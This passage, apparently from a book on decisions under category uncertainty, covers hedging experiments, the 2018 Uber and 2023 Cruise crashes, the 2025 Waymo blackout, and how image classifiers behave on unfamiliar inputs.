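Jones is now an acceptable book for both kinds of student but the best for neither, which makes choosing it a hedged action. It is the right choice as long as the probability that the student is a science student is below about 80%. Above that, the chance of needing a business book is too small to justify giving up the better science book.

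People chose the hedged option in 70% of cases when the category was uncertain and 34% when it was nearly certain. They chose the book that suited only the less likely category in 1.7% of cases, so very few were picking a category at random in proportion to its probability. Most people were consistent across stories. Under high uncertainty, 54 of 85 hedged in all or all but one of the stories, and 14 committed to the more likely category just as consistently.

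The rates of 56% and 70% are well above the 30 to 47% in the standard drawings experiments, so people did hedge more when choosing than when predicting, but the choice itself may not be the reason. At 95/5, the hedged option was wrong, yet it still received between a quarter and a third of choices. This suggests that many people like an option that does fairly well in every column and pay little attention to the odds. If the same share of choices at 65/35 had this cause, only 32 to 37 percentage points of the hedging there would reflect the odds. That is not far above the quarter of answers that Murphy and colleagues attribute to real hedging in the drawings task.

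The stories also gave every relevant number in a short list. In the snail experiments, this made people hedge more in predictions too. A fair test would give two groups the same numbers and ask one for a prediction and the other for a choice, which none of these experiments did.

The layout of the numbers also affected people's choices. In the three-book experiments, people took the hedged option 59% of the time when the figures were grouped by kind of student and 45% when they were grouped by book. Chen and colleagues had thought that people might hedge more with grouping by book, which put both kinds of student side by side. Grouping by kind of student did not clearly improve people's choices, because it encouraged hedging at 95/5 as well as at 65/35. At 95/5, when the category was nearly certain, it reduced how often people made the best available choice by 20 percentage points.

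## The 2018 Uber crash: a pedestrian classified as vehicle, bicycle and unknown object

Self-driving cars also predict from categories, using software that sorts nearby objects into classes such as vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian and uses the class to forecast where each object will go. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

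The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. It drove itself along a mapped route while a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed.

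### How the software predicted movement

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. Most classes had a typical goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, to generate possible paths. If one of these paths crossed the car's own, the car would adjust its speed or steering.

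Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path and treated it as new. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary, so it ignored them unless they were already in the car's way. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their measured velocity, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

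An object's past movement doesn't depend on its class. Something that has moved two metres to the right has done so whether it is a bicycle or a person. Discarding the history when the class changes might make sense if the change meant that the sensors had picked up a different object.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes. The pedestrian was walking from the central median on the car's left towards the right side of the road. The NTSB used the car's log to reconstruct what the software did. In the table, "left lane" means the other through lane.

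| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
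| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the evidence that she was crossing. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software had a little history to use, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, in line with the goal it gave to vehicles and bicycles. Like most people in the drawings experiments, it predicted from one category at a time. The repeated switching was a sign that the classification was unreliable, but the car wasn't designed to become more cautious in response.

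At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software assumed that "other" objects stay still, so it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction in which she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds the plan no longer worked. The car was slowing slightly by then, but only because it had a right turn coming up.

The NTSB says the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. This better explains why the software assigned her no goal than why it failed to classify her as a pedestrian, because the NTSB also says the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for jaywalking.

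### The one-second pause before braking

Uber had limited the software's braking to a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), and the deceleration could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second (a jerk of 5 m/s³). If avoiding a collision required harder or more sudden braking, the software treated the situation as an emergency and did not brake for one second, which the NTSB calls action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

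Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This concern was reasonable, since a car that often brakes without cause is more likely to be hit from behind. Uber's records for the 18 months before the crash list 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed hard braking.

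In the terms of the road-debris example, the pause was a way of asking before acting. It began 1.2 seconds before impact, and during it the car covered about 19 of the roughly 21 metres left, leaving almost no distance for braking. The pause relied on the operator to act, but the software did not alert her until the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

By then, no braking within the limits could prevent the collision. Uber had programmed the software to brake as hard as those limits allowed only if that could prevent a crash. Otherwise, the software would only give an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking harder to make the crash less severe. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

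### Whether the car could have stopped

The software classified the pedestrian as a bicycle for the first time 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44.6 mph (19.94 m/s). The table shows the distance the car would have needed to stop within Uber's limits.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach full permitted braking | 7 ÷ 5 | 1.4 s |
| Distance covered in that time | 19.94 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6 | 25.6 m |
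| Speed at the end of it | 19.94 − 5 × 1.4² ÷ 2 | 15.04 m/s |
| Distance from there to a stop | 15.04² ÷ (2 × 7) | 16.2 m |
| Total stopping distance | 25.6 + 16.2 | 41.8 m |

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the NTSB puts the car about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of collision. The car covered about 26 metres over the next 1.3 seconds, which left 48 metres. Calculating the remaining distance from the logged speeds for the last 2.6 seconds gives a similar figure of about 50 metres.

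The car could therefore have stopped about 6 metres short of the pedestrian if it had begun braking at once. At nearly 20 metres per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds would have used up those 6 metres. The brakes were strong enough for this stop, since police tests found that the car could decelerate at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. The one-second pause would not have applied, because the required braking was within Uber's limits.

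If the car had started braking 3.9 seconds before impact, a deceleration of about 3 m/s² would have been enough to stop it in time. At 1.2 seconds, it was too late to stop within the braking limits. Even without the pause, braking would have reduced the speed at impact only from 39 mph to about 35, because the deceleration would still have been building up when the car reached her. Given those limits, the wrong predictions of the previous few seconds did more harm than the pause.

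Slowing the car could have prevented the collision, even without a complete stop. The XC90 came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during autonomous driving, partly because the two companies expected their radars to interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations, this slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

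### What hedging would have required

Weighing the classes the software was switching between would not have helped. Suppose at 2.6 seconds it had given vehicle, bicycle and "other" a probability of one third each. By its rules, a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the left lane and an unknown object would stay where it was. None of these paths entered the car's lane, so the weighted probability of a collision would have been zero.

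Hedging would have been useful only if the software had also considered a class that implied crossing. If it had kept a 10% probability for "pedestrian" and predicted that a pedestrian there would walk into the car's path, the probability of a collision would have been about 10%. That is twice the threshold for slowing down in the debris example. The real threshold should be much lower, because killing someone is far worse relative to a short delay than the losses in that example suggest.

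Slowing down is the hedged action here. A car that follows this policy will sometimes slow for objects that don't cross its path. This is a milder version of the problem that led Uber to suppress braking. But gentle braking almost four seconds ahead is much less likely to cause a rear-end crash than an emergency stop.

Keeping the motion track would have been a more direct solution. Like the black smoke in the earlier diesel example, the pedestrian's movement was evidence whatever her class. She had just entered the left lane at 3.9 seconds and was partly in the car's lane by 1.5 seconds, so she crossed a lane 4.1 metres wide in about 2.4 seconds. Projecting that movement forward would have placed her in the car's lane when it arrived. The software would also have had to give her measured movement enough weight against the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle, or it might still have predicted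 travel along the left lane.

### Why the crash happened

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip, not the system's classification of the pedestrian. She was streaming a television show, and spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

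The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. The company assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators too little, and lacked adequate protection against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB also listed as factors that the pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, crossed away from a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee automated vehicle testing.

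Uber could have foreseen the problem with jaywalkers. Its operators encountered them on the road and trained for them with motorised dummies, yet the software never assumed that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intended to cross. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this risk. The company relied on the operator to handle whatever the software could not. Abstaining in this way works only if the operator is paying attention and has time to act.

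### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and used them along with the goals of the current class to predict its path. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second pause, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and let the system brake hard even when this could only make a crash less severe. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

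The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes how Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new software correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber had made other changes too, so this result doesn't show how much the retained history helped. If the software kept the correct class from then on, the rule for handling reclassified objects may have made little difference.

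Uber also told investigators that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms. But the company was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about how the software would behave at 45 mph.

### How newer systems handle an uncertain class

Changes of class are common enough to be a general problem. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee et al., 2021) reports that in a large set of Lyft driving recordings, the class the software rated most likely changed at some point for 2.1% of road users and objects. In one case, the software classified a pedestrian waiting to cross, right next to the recording car, as another car. Few of these errors were momentary, since a majority vote among the classifications over half a second corrected only 1 to 3% of them.

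Their own predictor, HAICU, uses the probability of every class along with the object's movement. They tested it on recordings from Tokyo in which the classes were more uncertain. Over three seconds, its most likely path was off by 0.65 metres on average, compared with 0.69 metres when it received only the most likely class. The researchers also tried predicting a separate path for each class and weighting the paths by probability, which is the closest of these methods to the textbook rule for a hedged prediction. The average error rose to 0.84 metres. They suspect that the predictions for different classes interfered with each other during training because all of them were fitted to the same observed path.

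Researchers at Uber had also used separate sets of outputs for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists in *MultiXNet* (Djuric, Cui and colleagues, 2020), a system that predicts movement directly from lidar data. Ivanovic and colleagues point out that the software planning the car's route must then either handle paths for every class or choose one class, which brings back the original problem.

Most published predictors still do not account for class uncertainty. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that existing methods usually assume perfect information about the surrounding objects. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested whether using class probabilities improves driving. They had a simulated car drive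 with predictions from HAICU, which uses these probabilities, and from Trajectron++, a similar predictor that does not. When the predictors looked eight seconds ahead, HAICU got an overall driving score of 0.79 and Trajectron++ got 0.55.

This result is weaker evidence for hedging than it looks, because the simulator supplied no class probabilities for HAICU to use while driving. Its advantage may come from training on uncertain classes, which could have improved its estimates of its own uncertainty. A much simpler method, which uses no classes and assumes that everything will keep moving at its current velocity, scored 0.72, much better than Trajectron++.

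Some researchers predict motion without first classifying objects. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, divide the area around the car into a grid and predict how each occupied cell will move. A wrong class therefore cannot distort the prediction, and the method can handle kinds of object missing from the training data. But it loses information that a class would provide, for instance that a pedestrian standing at the kerb may step out.

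Two papers address other weaknesses that contributed to the Tempe crash. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) addresses uncertainty about which detections belong to the same object. Its method passes this uncertainty to the predictor, so the predicted positions become less certain when several matches are plausible. *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting* (2026) describes a predictor that can learn new classes over time without losing performance on the old ones. Until the predictor has learned a class, the car still needs a safe way to treat objects of that class, and assuming they will stay still is risky.

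## Robotaxis choosing a fallback: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

Robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, so their designers must decide in advance what a car will do when something goes wrong or the software has low confidence. It can stop where it is, pull over, or request help from remote staff. Any of these can be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over when it should have stayed where it was, and dragged an injured pedestrian. In the same city in December 2025, cars run by Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo stopped to wait for help and blocked traffic.

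### The Cruise collision

The fullest account of the collision is in documents that Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators, which contain a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver then fled.

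The Cruise software tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and it predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But it only checked whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way. The pedestrian landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. The car began braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent calculated that braking the moment she landed could just have avoided contact, but concluded that a human driver would probably not have reacted in time.

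The car came to a stop 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath. It then set off again.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian and the anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | The traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a fault response, and the car begins to stop |
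| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

During the pullover, the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before a check for mechanical faults stopped it. The safety engineer Philip Koopman writes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The left-hand camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs, but it never recognised that someone was under the car.

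### Why the software chose "side impact"

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based partly on what the car had hit and where. It treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle, which avoided Uber's mistake of assuming that unknown objects stay still. In the 2023 collision, the software kept losing track of the pedestrian as she tumbled, and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. Exponent found that this did not change the car's response after the collision, because the software treated an unclassified object the same way as a pedestrian.

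The software wrongly classed the collision as a side impact. It had four categories of impact (front, rear, left side and right side) and chose between them using the tracked positions of objects just before contact. By then the pedestrian was so close that the car's lidar detected only one raised leg, bent up and out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car.

If the software had classified the collision as a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. It classified it as a side impact, which it ranked as less severe, and chose an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car to the lane at the edge of the road. The car was already in that lane, but its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still even though the software chose the wrong category.

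The anti-lock braking event and the glimpse of her legs were both evidence that something was under the car. Neither changed the response.

### When staying put is the hedged action

Cruise designed the pullover to get a car out of moving traffic after a collision. That makes sense if another vehicle has scraped the car's side, because that vehicle is no longer in its way. But after a frontal impact, a person may be lying in front of the car's wheels or between them.

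| Response | Person or object is beside the car | Person is in front of or under the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | The car blocks a lane, and another vehicle may run into it | The car does no further harm, and rescuers can reach the person |
| Pull over | The car clears the lane | The car runs over or drags the person |

Staying put is the hedged action because its result is tolerable whether the car was hit from the side or has a person in front of or under it. Suppose that blocking a lane has a loss of 1, dragging a person has a loss of 1,000, and pulling over after a true side impact has no loss. Pulling over is then the better choice only if the chance that someone is in front of or under the car is below 0.1%. It is hard to see how the software could have justified an estimate that low, since it had just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away and was treating whatever it had hit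 as a possible person. Staying put would not be a hedge in a place where it could also end in disaster, such as on a railway crossing.

Outsiders can't tell whether the software estimated any such probability, because Cruise blacked out much of the annex. Bryant Walker Smith criticises these redactions in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* and notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman recommends assuming that the documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something, and would not have driven on without investigating. This conclusion is more convincing because it counts against Exponent's client.

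The Cruise car would also have lost little by asking for help, because it had already stopped. In Tempe, by contrast, a one-second pause used up almost all the remaining braking distance. Remote staff connected to the Cruise car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for them would have been justified even if it held up traffic. He suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged the company to make them move on so quickly.

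California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had not told it about the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, described the defect as the cars' tendency to pull over after some collisions "instead of remaining stationary".

### The San Francisco blackout

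On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. Before crossing, a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it should go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

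Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had few problems until about 5 pm, when requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Mayor Daniel Lurie told The San Francisco Standard (2025) that he had called the company that day to ask it to remove its cars immediately.

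The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the four-way-stop rule itself seems to have worked well. But they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion or other drivers caused some of these, and that after over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases someone had to fetch the car, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long its staff took to answer them, so it is unclear how many stops the backlog caused.

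*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's evidence on the consequences. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of their time on the calls on hold, in one case for most of 53 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that its records are incomplete and cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

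### Why asking fails when every car asks at once

When one car is unsure, asking a person is sensible. A simple queue with made-up numbers shows why this can fail for a fleet. Suppose a company has 800 cars, and its staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once every 80 minutes, independently of the others, so the staff get ten requests a minute on average. By chance, more than 20 will arrive in about one minute out of 600, and the staff will soon catch up.

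If the power fails, and each car reaches a dark signal every ten minutes and requests confirmation at three in ten of them, the fleet sends 24 requests a minute.

| Illustrative figures | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 10 | 24 |
| Most that staff can answer per minute | 20 | 20 |
| Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Few or none | 120 |
| Wait for the next car that asks | Under a minute | 6 minutes |

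The staff can still answer five of every six requests, but the queue grows by four cars a minute. After ten minutes, any car that joins it will wait at least two minutes. How much a car loses by asking was fixed in the road-debris example, but now it depends on how many other cars are asking. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem.

In a real queue, stuck cars don't reach new signals, which slows the growth in requests, but they also block the road for others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. He suspects that robotaxi companies are poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would explain. In Axios's *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), experts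 suspected that the blackout had also disrupted the mobile network connecting the cars to remote staff, a problem that extra staff would not have solved.

### When stopping is the wrong default

When a self-driving car cannot continue its trip, it should reach a state engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, this only means a stable stop, which need not be the least risky option. Smith has argued for years that the industry standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't be classed as able to handle its own fallback.

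Another made-up example shows how a growing queue can change the best choice. A car at a dark junction estimates a 1% chance that crossing would be a serious mistake, which would bring a loss of 1,000. Parking nearby has a loss of 5, mostly because it interrupts the passenger's trip. The loss from waiting for an answer depends on how long the car blocks the junction.

| Action | Expected loss if staff answer in 30 seconds | Expected loss if staff answer in 10 minutes |
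|---|---|---|
| Wait at the junction for an answer | 1 | 20 |
| Cross without an answer | 10 | 10 |
| Park nearby | 5 | 5 |

The car's uncertainty about the signal is the same in both columns. Waiting is best if the answer comes quickly, but if it comes slowly, parking is best and waiting is worse than crossing. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, which is roughly what the Cruise car did, with terrible results. Pulling over was a reasonable fallback in the blackout because there was no reason to think anyone was under the cars.

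Parking also needs free space at the kerb and a clear path to it, so it works best before the streets fill up. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, when many cars may already have been stuck.

### Telling the cars about the outage

Nearly all the cars were requesting the same information, so one message could have answered many requests at once. Waymo says it can now tell its cars which regions have a blackout, which reduces the number of requests. Suppose that on an ordinary day, nine out of ten signals that look dark to a car are really dead, and the car has failed to detect the light on the tenth. If dead signals become 100 times as common in a blackout, the odds that a dark-looking signal is dead rise from 9:1 to 900:1. A car with the blackout information can then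 put the probability at 99.9%, so it has little need to send a request.

However, knowing that a signal is dead doesn't always tell a car what to do. Police officers directed traffic at some junctions during the blackout, and drivers must then follow the officers instead of the four-way-stop rule. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis to fix problems at closed freeway lanes and at junctions where people direct traffic, according to Mack Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. If a car crosses dark junctions more decisively but misreads an officer's signals, knowing that the traffic signal is dead could make it more likely to commit to the wrong rule.

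Waymo also added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner.

### Criticism and regulation

Waymo called the blackout "a novel challenge", but outside experts thought the company should have expected it. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that it was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. Koopman called it a preview of what would happen in an earthquake. An earthquake could be much harder to deal with, since it might damage roads and phone networks as well as the power supply. SFMTA asked regulators to require companies to write emergency plans, test them with local agencies, and expand them as their fleets grow.

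In its January filing, Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules. At a city hearing in March, the company apologised for the disruption, but SFCTA reports that it would not say how many remote staff it had for each car or how long its cars had blocked traffic. Both figures are needed to judge whether the queue could build up again.

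In May, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion to more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review and that the DMV is responsible for whether the cars can drive safely, so the approval did not settle whether Waymo had handled the blackout well.

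The DMV took stronger action in November 2026, when it banned Waymo from California's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that it did so because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones and one had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. These cars kept going when they should have held back, so a rule that only made them less willing to stop would have made things worse.

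A week after the ban took effect, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. Marking areas without power does not help a car facing deep water. A system that detected sudden rises in requests, whatever their cause, could at least alert staff that many cars had run into the same problem.

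## Image classifiers on unfamiliar pictures

Waymo and Cruise chose in advance what their cars would do when something went wrong. An image classifier also has a kind of fallback, but it usually results from training rather than from anyone's choice. The classifier outputs a probability for each of its categories, however strange the picture is. Research since 2018 has found two patterns that seem to conflict. Some unfamiliar inputs make a classifier almost certain of one category, while others push its output towards the same set of probabilities whatever the picture shows.

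### From scores to probabilities

A neural network passes a picture through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds learned constants called biases, and applies a simple function to the result. Researchers call the numbers that the middle layers produce features. The last layer turns the features into one score per category, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

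P(category k) = e^(score of k) ÷ sum over all categories of e^(score)

If a classifier gives a picture scores of 3 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. Scores of −7, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. The probabilities therefore can't show that none of the categories fits, which was the problem with the exhaust pipe on the road.

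The probabilities also depend on the size of the differences between scores. Doubling the first set of scores raises the probability of "dog" to 98%, and halving it lowers the probability to 63%. High confidence requires only that one score be much higher than the others.

### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of network can become almost certain about inputs far from its training data. These networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. They divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score follows a straight-line formula.

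The proof multiplies all of an input's numbers by a growing factor, α. Beyond some value of α, the input stays in one region, so each score changes at a constant rate. Unless the top two categories have the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit. If the score for "dog" rises by 2 for each unit of α and the score for "cat" by 1.9, the gap is about 10 when α is 100. With only those two categories, the probability of "dog" is then over 99.99%. Dividing every score by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that the same confidence is reached at a larger α. Declining to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because confidence is high for these inputs.

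Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not apply directly to pictures. Hein and colleagues tested it by multiplying random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on small photographs in ten categories. Most of the results were no longer valid images. But after the researchers forced them back into the valid range, each of the four classifiers tested was still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of them.

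Confidence was lower for unfamiliar inputs that nobody had altered in this way. The table gives the average probability of the top category.

| Classifier trained on | Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | Letters 82%, clothing 65% | 46% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 95% | House numbers 80%, other objects 76% | 83% |

These figures are lower than those for familiar pictures but still far too high. Both classifiers had ten categories, so a classifier with no useful information should have given each category about 10%.

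### The optimal constant solution

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied how a network's output changes as pictures become more unusual. They compared the output with the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network gave it for every picture. That solution depends on the loss, the formula that training is meant to minimise.

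Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right category. If a fraction f_k of the training pictures belongs to category k, and the network always gives that category a probability of q_k, the average loss is

L = −(sum over categories of f_k × ln q_k)

The probabilities must add up to one, so raising one means lowering another. At the minimum, moving a little probability between two categories doesn't change the loss, so f_k ÷ q_k must be the same for every category. Since the fractions f_k and the probabilities q_k both add up to one, that ratio must be one. The optimal constant solution therefore gives each category a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

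If half the training pictures are dogs, 30% are cats and 20% are horses, three possible constant outputs compare as follows:

| Dog | Cat | Horse | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 2.31 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.03 |

If a network trained with squared error always outputs the number c, its average loss is the average of (c − y)², where y is the right answer for each example. The slope of this loss with respect to c is 2 × (c − the average of y), which is zero when c equals the average of y. For a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the optimal constant solution is therefore the average age in its training data.

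Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unusual inputs. For example, they trained networks on photographs, then tested them on sketches and artistic renderings of the same kinds of object. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a separate, simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily this model could do so, the closer the networks' outputs generally came to the optimal constant solution. The pattern appeared with images and text, and with three loss functions. The researchers measured the distance between the output and the constant solution for each input separately, so confident errors in opposite directions could not cancel out and look like hedging.

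One of the losses trained the network to predict a number and its margin of error. The margin grew as inputs became more unusual, so a general shrinking of the outputs does not fully explain the drift.

### Why the signal fades

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by what happens inside the network:

1. Training pictures produce features that lie mostly along a small number of directions, meaning particular combinations of values. The weights of the next layer come to respond mainly to those directions.
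2. An unusual picture produces features that lie partly outside them. The next layer responds weakly, so the signal shrinks.
3. This happens again in later layers, and the signal shrinks further.
4. The biases are the same for every picture. Once the signal is weak, they largely determine the output.
5. The output that the biases produce on their own is close to the optimal constant solution.

The researchers checked these steps in networks trained on digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers weakened, and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions the weights respond to. They also calculated a network's output with all the features at a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the optimal constant solution. A larger network tested on sketches showed the same trends.

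Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) help explain the last step in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. They found that networks learn the average answer before they learn to tell inputs apart, and proved this for simplified networks with bias terms. People who learned a similar task over three days also showed signs of this early phase.

Kang and colleagues' theory covers a simplified case, a deep ReLU network with two categories and no biases, trained in infinitely small steps. If the network is deep and wide enough, each layer learns to respond almost entirely to a single direction. An input whose features have little component in that direction at even one layer then produces a weak output. The researchers hypothesize that unusual inputs have such features, but the theory doesn't prove it. If a bias is added to the last layer, its learned value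 depends on the training examples closest to the boundary between the categories. The bias matches the optimal constant solution only if those examples contain the same mix of categories as the whole training set.

### How both results can be true

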